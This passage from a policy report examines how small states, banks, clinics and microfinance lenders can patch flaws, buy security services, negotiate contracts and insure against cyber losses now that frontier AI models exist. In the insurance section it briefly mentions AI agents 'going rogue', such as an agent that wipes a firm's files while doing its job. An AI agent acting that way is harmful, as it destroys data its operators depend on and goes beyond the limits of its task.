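Faster repair by software makers also means more work for their customers, who have to test and install the patches. In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its monthly batches to keep growing. If the imaginary department spends half its time preparing fixes and half testing and installing them, an AI that did all the preparation would raise the department's output from 25 fixes a week to 50. With 80 new flaws arriving each week, 300 would still be open after ten weeks. A department that only installs other people's patches has little preparation to hand over, so it would gain much less.

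For such a department, AI may be most useful for deciding what to fix first, because most flaws never cause harm. In Mandiant's 2023 data, 72 percent of the flaws with a published working attack or demonstration had no known victims. Suppose attackers will use 8 of the 80 flaws that arrive in a week. If staff fix 25 in the order they arrive, they can expect to fix two or three of those eight. If a model ranked seven of the eight among its top 25, the same staff could fix all seven. Without the ranking, they would need to fix 70 flaws a week to do as well.

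*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by Britain's AI Security Institute and the NCSC, adds spotting intruders and automating the response. These measures can help even when there is no flaw to repair. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

### Which systems in a small state it reaches

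Warnings help least with old equipment. The owner of a ten-year-old router doesn't have its code and usually couldn't load a home-made fix onto it. Even when makers supply patches, owners are slow to install them on this kind of device. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reported in 2025 that organisations had fully patched barely half of the flaws attackers had used in remote-access and other internet-facing equipment, taking a median of 32 days. A small state would do better to spend its money on replacing old routers.

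Foreign-run services do benefit, but the country has no control over how much. If the vendor of the bank's account-keeping software uses AI to find and fix a flaw in its own data centre, the island is safer by the next morning without having to do anything. If the vendor does not, the bank can only complain. Verizon found outside suppliers involved in nearly half of all breaches, 60 percent more than a year earlier, so a bank should ask how quickly a vendor fixes serious flaws before signing a contract with it.

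AI repair could help a small state most with software that its government commissioned. Foreign testers have little reason to check, say, a tax portal that a local contractor wrote in 2014 before emigrating. If the government holds the code and the right to change it, an officer can ask a model to find the flaws and draft fixes, then test the fixes on a copy of the portal with last year's returns. The officer still needs enough skill to notice when a fix makes the portal calculate the wrong tax. Many governments will find that they never got the code, so new contracts should require the contractor to hand it over.

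Some public-sector software is open source, which puts it between the last two cases. Anthropic's dashboard lists a serious flaw in DHIS2, a free program that health ministries in many poorer countries use to collect statistics on disease and clinics. The flaw could let an attacker send commands to the database through a search filter. A single fix from the maintainers works for every ministry, but each ministry that runs its own copy still has to install the fix.

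### What measurement would settle it

Researchers could record four dates for each serious flaw in a sample of small-state systems: when somebody found it, when the maker released a patch, when the system's owner heard about the patch, and when the owner installed it. In the earlier example, the vendor needs 20 days to release a patch and the bank needs another 40 to install it. If the bank hears of the patch after two of those 40 days, a model that cut the vendor's time to five days would protect the bank on day 45. A technician who instead cut the bank's installation time from 38 days to ten would protect it on day 32. For the tax portal, the longest delay may be the years before anyone looks for flaws, in which case the model would save much more time than the technician.

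Those dates leave out flaws that only attackers know about, so researchers also need to check, for a sample of break-ins, whether a patch existed on the day the attacker got in. If it did in 40 of 50 cases, the true share would probably lie between about 70 and 90 percent, and donors should pay for technicians before model access. A share below half would favor funding model access first, though mainly to give the vendors better access.

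A shortage of warning or repair would not explain many break-ins. In Verizon's data, attackers got in through a software flaw in only 31 percent of the breaches where the way in was known. Finding more flaws or patching them faster would not have stopped the attackers who used a stolen login in Costa Rica, or those who probably got into Vanuatu's systems through deceptive emails.

National response teams could collect most of this by adding two questions to the form they already fill in after an incident, asking how the attacker got in and whether a patch existed that day. A regional network could then publish the totals without naming any victim.

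## How smaller firms can limit and carry the loss

When a patch comes too late, the firm usually has to pay for the damage itself. Big companies have security departments to prevent such losses and large reserves to cover them, while small firms buy most of their protection, often from the same few sellers.

The first of three imaginary firms is the island's bank, which has 40 employees and rents its account-keeping software. The second is a clinic with 12 staff that keeps patient records on a cloud service and uses an AI tool to write up consultations. The third is a software company with 25 staff that makes the clinic's appointment system and sells it to 199 other clinics. A break-in at the bank or the clinic would mainly hurt its own customers, but one at the software company could stop work at all 200 clinics on the same morning.

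### A certified baseline

A security baseline is a short list of precautions that every firm should take, and certification means that an outsider has checked the firm's account of its precautions. Britain has run such a scheme, Cyber Essentials, since 2014. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, lists the scheme's five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can log in to what, protection against malware, and security updates. If the certificate covers the whole of a British organisation with a turnover below £20 million, it comes with cyber liability insurance.

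The clinic would have to update its laptops, change the router's factory password, close the account of a receptionist who left last year and add a second login step for the records system. This would take perhaps three days. The software company has a commercial reason to do the same, since large customers often ask for a certificate before they buy.

None of the five controls in the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme covers backups, which allowed Costa Rica's oil company and Tonga to restore their systems. The scheme gives firms 14 days to install urgent updates, but the National Cyber Security Centre, which oversees it, now says organisations should be able to patch internet-facing systems within hours.

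The best-known evidence for the scheme is that certified organisations are 92 percent less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones, according to the NCSC. The figure comes from the provider of the scheme's free insurance, and it compares firms that chose certification with firms that didn't. Those that chose it are probably more careful in other ways, and some may have forgotten that they have a free policy to claim on. The government can't check the figure against its own records. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in December 2025 that officials know who holds a certificate but not who has reported an incident, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025).

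Still, these differences would have to be very large to explain the whole figure. If the certificate only halved the chance of a claim, the firms that seek it would have to claim 84 percent less than others for unrelated reasons (0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08). Halving is therefore a fairly cautious guess about the effect so far. It is a less safe guess about next year, because the 92 percent figure dates from long before attackers had anything like Mythos. The Record reported a minister quoting it in 2024, on the scheme's tenth anniversary.

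Few firms have signed up to the scheme. CyberSmart, a company that sells help with certification, counts 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, which would cover about 3.3 percent of British businesses with employees, up from 2.7 percent a year earlier. In a government survey, 30 percent of businesses reported following the scheme, according to Computer Weekly, but the survey covers medium and large firms, and it is easier to report following a standard than to pass an assessment.

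Small firms may even be getting worse at protecting themselves. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a yearly study by DSIT, the British technology department, questioned organisations between August and December 2025, before Mythos. Compare the Cloud's *UK cyber breaches survey 2026* reports that small businesses lost some of the previous year's gains in basic precautions, and that only 15 percent of companies reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. But ransomware fell to 1 percent, from 3 percent in each of the two previous surveys, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*.

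The survey also counts only the attacks that firms notice. In the 2025/2026 edition, 42 percent of the smallest businesses and 69 percent of large ones reported a breach or attack, according to Solicitors Journal's *Cyber security breaches affecting UK businesses*. Small firms probably attract fewer attacks, but a firm with no security staff will also miss more of them.

### What the baseline is worth

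Suppose, for illustration, that the clinic has a 3 percent chance each year of an attack that costs it $400,000 in cancelled appointments, repairs and legal bills. The average yearly loss is 0.03 × $400,000 = $12,000. A baseline that costs $6,000 a year and halves the chance brings the average loss down to $6,000. The clinic spends $6,000 to save $6,000, so an owner who looks only at averages has no reason to adopt it.

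But the clinic has only $150,000 in reserve, so the attack would close it. The baseline cuts that risk from 3 percent a year to 1.5 percent, which lowers the chance of closing over ten years from about 26 percent to 14 percent. Most owners would want the baseline at break-even, and many would pay extra for it. A large hospital group that could absorb the $400,000 would have less reason to care.

The answer depends on how much the baseline reduces the chance of a loss. If it cut the chance by only a quarter, the clinic would pay $6,000 to save $3,000, and its ten-year risk of closing would still be 20 percent. The clinic might then do better to spend the money on a tested backup, which would reduce the size of the loss rather than its likelihood. If the clinic could recover its records in two days and keep the loss under $150,000, it would survive.

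### Sharing a night shift

The best purchase available to the island's bank is probably a managed security service. The provider installs monitoring software on its clients' computers and sends the alarms to one control room, where analysts sort them. If the contract allows it, an analyst can cut an infected machine off from the network at any hour. Ten analysts on $50,000 each can staff two desks around the clock. With 50 clients, the wages come to $10,000 per client, compared with about $250,000 for a bank that staffs a single desk itself.

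The provider watches only what the contract lists, so it may never see the AI tool that a doctor installed last month. Its staffing also assumes that alarms arrive at different times. If one new flaw sets off alarms at all 50 clients on the same night, each of the two analysts on duty has 25 clients to handle. At half an hour per client, they finish the last ones after twelve and a half hours.

Attackers can also reach a firm through its provider, which has access to every client's systems. In July 2021 criminals exploited a flaw in Kaseya's software, which such providers use to manage their customers' computers, and spread ransomware to as many as 1,500 businesses. Technology suppliers in finance have the same problem. In July 2024 ransomware hit a company that served hundreds of small banks in rural India, and nearly 300 institutions lost their payment systems, according to FinDev Gateway's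 *FinDev Guide to Mythos*, written for people who provide financial services to the poor. Customers could not pay digitally or withdraw cash, though nobody reported stolen money.

Sharing a supplier may still have been the right choice for each of those banks. Suppose each of 300 banks would have a 5 percent yearly chance of an outage on its own, and the shared supplier has a 1 percent chance. Sharing cuts the average from 15 bank outages a year to three. But the 15 would come on different days, when a customer could borrow cash from a cousin who banks elsewhere. With the shared supplier, all 300 banks would have an outage on the same day about once in a hundred years, and nobody in the district could withdraw anything. Each bank reasonably cares about the average, so a regulator has to think about the day they all go down. It can require each bank to keep a copy of its balances where the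 supplier can't reach or delete it, and to know how to disconnect the supplier.

A sector information-sharing group costs less but offers less. It passes warnings between firms in one industry, much as a regional CERT network does between countries. British financial firms and authorities work together in the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. In a joint statement, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority pointed firms to the group's May 2026 webinar on frontier AI. Small members mostly receive warnings rather than send them, which is fair if large members benefit from having fewer infected firms around them.

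Such groups tend to produce advice for their biggest members. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the good practices British regulators published in October 2025 for recovering from cyber attacks came mainly from large, complex firms. Some of this advice also suits small firms. The most mature firms judge an outage by the value and number of payments it blocks as well as by its length. A forty-person bank could do the same and find that a six-hour outage on payday matters more than a two-day outage in the middle of the month. The clinic probably won't have time to join any group, and would do better with a managed provider that belongs to one.

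### What a contract can do

The EU has written the most detailed rules for contracts between financial firms and their technology suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms. A bank under DORA must keep a register of all its technology contracts, check whether it relies too heavily on one supplier, and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports an important function. Its contracts have to cover certain points:

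- where the supplier processes and stores the data, and how the bank gets the data back if the supplier goes bankrupt;
- the level of service, and help during an incident either free or at a price the two sides have already agreed;
- the bank's right to end the contract;
- for important functions, tested contingency plans, rights of inspection for the bank and its supervisor, and continued service while the bank moves elsewhere.

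European supervisors can also name a supplier as critical to the financial system and inspect it themselves. If it refuses them information or access, they can impose daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover. The supervisors' first list, in November 2025, had nineteen companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer. Britain has a similar power and used it in July 2026 to name four American cloud providers. Seers reported in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, an adviser to the finance ministry, had suggested adding AI companies.

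A bank with forty employees will not send inspectors to Amazon, but it gains from DORA because every bank in the EU needs the same clauses, so the supplier has a standard version ready. The island's bank is outside the EU, but it could ask for the European version, and the worst the supplier can do is refuse. DORA covers only finance, so the clinic would have to negotiate the return of its data, a notice period, and the AI continuity terms that the American law firm Spencer Fane recommends.

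Contracts rarely bring in much money after a disaster. Suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If a clinic pays a software company $4,000 a year and loses $400,000, it can recover only 1 percent of its loss under that limit. Removing the limit would not help much, because 200 clinics with the same loss would be claiming $80 million from a company with 25 staff. Liability law would not cover the rest either, since the EU's new rules let only individuals claim.

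The software company can limit the damage more cheaply than its customers can. It can store each clinic's data separately, so that an intruder who gets into one account does not reach the other 199. It can also send an update to ten clinics first and to the rest a few hours later, which would limit the harm from a faulty update. In *(Don't Let Them Be) Too Small To Save* (2026), Ogden, a researcher on financial services for the poor, writes that many recent outages in rich countries happened because institutions rushed to patch new flaws and botched the job.

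### Which British banks got Mythos

Some banks also wanted to search for flaws themselves. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that on 16 April 2026 Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain, Ireland and northern Europe, expected British financial institutions to get Mythos within a week. Six weeks later they still did not have it. Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026) reported that Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, said Anthropic was willing to provide it but the US administration seemed to be delaying access.

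The next week OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Cyber to nine major British banks, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, while NatWest and Santander already had access, according to FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool*. In mid-July Harriet Rees, Starling Bank's chief information officer and another adviser to the finance ministry, told Seers that only a very small number of banks in Britain had Mythos, mainly the British arms of American lenders. By then Anthropic had said it had begun releasing Mythos 5 outside the United States.

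For at least three months, some American lenders in London could use a tool that their British competitors could not. It is hard to know whether the delay harmed the British banks, because they had OpenAI's model for about half of that time. Banks told the FCA that models work best with the right organisation and controls around them, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). A bank that got Mythos in April might not have gained much if it lacked people to check the model's findings.

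Small banks were in neither group, but they can ask whether their software vendors have access. In November, British regulators published further advice, which firms don't have to follow, on the shrinking time firms have to fix flaws, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch flaws* (2026). The Bank of England will add frontier AI threats to its 2027 resilience test, Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported. A useful scenario would be the failure of a vendor that dozens of small banks share. The Bank warned in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that common technologies and providers are tying the financial system more closely together.

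### What insurers will pay for

A cyber insurance policy usually covers investigators, data recovery, lost income and customers' claims. The firm bears the first part of any loss, called the excess, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. In the illustrative case, the clinic has $150,000 and could lose $400,000, so it needs at least $250,000 from elsewhere.

Suppose a policy covers the part of a loss between $100,000 and $400,000. With the baseline in place, the insurer expects to pay 0.015 × $300,000 = $4,500 a year, and might charge $8,000 to cover its costs and profit. The clinic then spends $14,000 a year on the baseline and the policy, plus an average of $1,500 in losses it bears itself. That is $3,500 a year more than the $12,000 it would lose on average with no protection, but the clinic can survive the attack.

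The same policy can fail if its limit is too low for losses that start at a supplier. If the insurer pays at most $150,000 for these, the clinic has to find the other $250,000 and closes anyway, after years of paying premiums.

In Britain, 62 percent of small businesses reported having cyber insurance in *Cyber security breaches survey 2025*, up from 49 percent a year earlier. Their losses are usually modest. Among businesses whose worst breach cost them anything, the average cost was £3,550. Computer Weekly cites other government research that puts the average incident at £195,000, presumably because it counts only serious incidents. Insurance makes sense for those, so a firm that can pay £3,550 from its current account should choose a high excess and a high limit.

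AI makes it harder to tell which insurance policy pays for a loss. In a September 2026 report, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM describe four kinds of loss: a payment fraud using a faked voice or video, an AI-related data breach, a faulty AI output that harms someone else, and an outage at an important AI provider. According to Hinton (2026) in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, each falls under different policies, and AXA XL does not say which. The island's bank would worry most about the fraud, and the clinic about an AI-written note with the wrong dose. A firm with one cheap cyber policy may be covered only for the data breach.

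Some insurers have also started to exclude AI losses, though most take no position, according to Hinton (2026) in *RAND Read The Filings*. The findings come from Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, who read the policy documents that insurers file with American state regulators. They counted the insurers that take no position by elimination, so that number is less certain than the number of exclusions. When a policy doesn't address AI, the insurer may later dispute whether it covers an AI loss. By July more insurers were preparing exclusions, according to Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

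Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions. A clause that excludes losses "arising out of" AI would fairly clearly apply to the clinic's note-taking tool, but it is much less clear whether it would apply to ransomware that a criminal wrote with a model's help. If it does, the clinic may soon have no cover for the attacks it fears most. AI agents raise another problem, because an agent that wipes a firm's files while doing its job may not meet the definition of a hack that insurers have spent years developing. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes insurers rethinking their terms for this reason.

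A small firm can ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether its policy pays if an attacker used AI, if a supplier's AI fails, or if the firm disconnects itself as a precaution, as several governments did in November.

Insurers have some good reason for caution, because they set prices from past claims and AI hardly appears in those. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in a yearly survey by the insurer Allianz, but that it is not among the top twenty causes of insurance claims. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's centre for AI claims, thinks insurers record most AI losses under other labels and that the confirmed ones are "just the tip of the iceberg". Allianz sells insurance and so benefits from worried customers, but the labelling problem is plausible, since a clerk who gets a fake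 call rarely learns whether AI generated the voice.

Generative AI also fails three of the insurance industry's nine standard criteria for what it can cover and strains five more, according to research by the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. CSIS fears that insurers will in effect ban useful products by refusing to cover them. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also identifies the opposite problem, that insurers that say nothing about AI agents are carrying a risk they have not priced.

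Shared suppliers make the problem much harder. If all 200 of the software company's clinics bought the illustrative policy from one insurer, the insurer would collect $1.6 million a year. One break-in at the software company could cost the insurer 200 × $300,000 = $60 million, or more than 37 years of premiums. An insurer that understood this would exclude failures at shared suppliers or set a low limit for them, so small firms would get little or none of the cover they need for such failures.

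### Too small to save

Microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor customers, have the least protection. Mobile money companies, which serve many of the same people, keep customers' balances in phone-based accounts and rely on shopkeepers, called agents, to take in and pay out cash.

Ogden argues that three changes have made small lenders much more exposed to attack over the past twenty years. Nearly four out of five adults now have a formal financial account. Lenders reached the poorest customers by going digital, because handling cash is expensive. And an attack now costs almost nothing, so criminals can try everyone, including a rural lender in South Asia. An intruder could also use a small lender to get into the bigger institutions where it has accounts. Ogden thinks the industry has worried mostly about scams against individual customers, when whole systems are in danger.

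Ogden describes the response in low- and middle-income countries as "materially indistinguishable from zero". That is too harsh on central banks, since Ghana's acted within two days, but it may be close to the truth for the lenders. The Financial Access Initiative, a research centre at New York University, noted that such lenders were missing from the Project Glasswing lists and warned that in a crisis the authorities might treat them as "too small to protect". Ogden works there, so this is not a separate opinion. But FinDev Gateway independently found it unclear whether Glasswing's benefits would reach microfinance lenders and mobile money operators.

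Some benefits still reach smaller firms through patches for common software, but a lender whose loan records sit in a local contractor's program gets none. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, warned in June 2026 that models like Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system". She also said that patching costs money and that governments need room in their budgets for it, according to Stan (2026) in *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*. Her point about funding matters more to a small lender, which can do nothing about Mythos but may be able to get help paying for a new server.

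Ghana's restrictions show how an emergency measure can burden some people more than others. Along with capping withdrawals, the central bank told banks to open for longer so that customers could make bigger transactions in person, according to The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *Bank of Ghana limits transactions following digital service disruptions* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of Ghana Tightens Digital-Payment Limits Amid Cyberattack Reports* (2026) reported that the central bank also set daily and monthly ceilings for mobile money agents. A trader in Accra could walk to a branch, but one in a village with a single agent and no branch probably had to wait. These limits were reasonable, but a central bank could set higher ceilings for agents in places without a bank.

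The cheapest preparations suit a lender with few staff. It can print or export every customer's balance each night, give paper receipts during an outage, and promise in advance not to charge for late repayments while its systems are down. Customers who have just opened their first account will find little use in the usual advice given in rich countries, which is to keep accounts at two banks.

Even a well-capitalized bank can find itself unable to open its own accounts. Among 1,415 banks in emerging and developing economies, the median had capital worth 18.2 percent of its risk-weighted assets in 2024, and 78 percent could survive a sharp rise in bad loans, according to World Bank figures in The New Statesman. A firm that couldn't open its accounts would need cash quickly, but central banks often lend only to licensed banks, which leaves out many microfinance lenders and mobile money companies.

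### When the state should pay

Governments already rescue large victims. After a cyber attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan in September 2025 to help the company and its suppliers. Compare the Cloud puts the company's losses at around £500 million. No minister would arrange a loan for one clinic, and even 200 affected clinics might struggle to get a meeting. A rule for government aid, written before any attack, therefore helps small firms more than large ones, which can ask for help when they need it.

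The state should act as insurer of last resort when a loss meets two conditions. It must hit so many firms at once that private insurers won't cover it at a price small firms can afford, and those firms must provide something people need and can't quickly get elsewhere. A shared supplier's failure that closes 200 clinics meets both conditions, as does an attack on the island's only bank. A ransomware attack on a single clinic doesn't, because ordinary insurance can cover it.

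AI Frontiers suggests copying the American scheme for terrorism insurance, which Congress created in 2002 after the attacks of 11 September. Insurers must offer the cover. After a large enough attack, they pay a first share of the losses. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest and can later recover money through a charge on policies. In the illustrative case, insurers might pay the first $10 million of the $60 million loss. The government would pay $40 million of the remaining $50 million, and insurers would pay the other $10 million. A charge of $4 million a year across all cyber policies would repay the government in ten years.

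The American scheme requires the Treasury Secretary to certify that an event was terrorism. This would work badly for cyber attacks because it can be hard to establish who was responsible. Montenegro's government, for example, could not agree on who had attacked it. A better trigger would be something anyone can observe, such as 50 clinics or five payment companies being out of service for more than two days.

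A guarantee could make firms careless, so it should pay in full only to those that had a baseline certificate and a tested backup before the attack. If this rule would make a careless bank's customers lose their savings, the government should protect their deposits, keep payments running and let the bank's owners lose their investment. The guarantee should not cover ransoms.

The island's treasury is too small to insure its only bank. Caribbean governments faced a similar problem with hurricanes, and since 2007 they have paid into a shared fund, CCRIF, that pays out within 14 days when a storm passes an agreed strength. A cyber version could pay out once bank payments had been down for an agreed number of hours. It would need backing from a richer government or a development bank, because one software flaw could hit every member in a night, whereas a hurricane usually hits only a few. According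 to Ogden, Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, sees a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year. At those odds, the fund would have to charge its members a third of the payout every year, which no small state would pay, so the backer would have to carry most of the risk as aid.

The software company has the weakest claim of the three firms, because its customers need an appointment system and don't much care who makes it. If it fails after a break-in, the government would do better to pay to move the 200 clinics to another product. The move would be much quicker if each clinic's contract had required the company to store a copy of its code and a weekly copy of the clinic's data with a third party.
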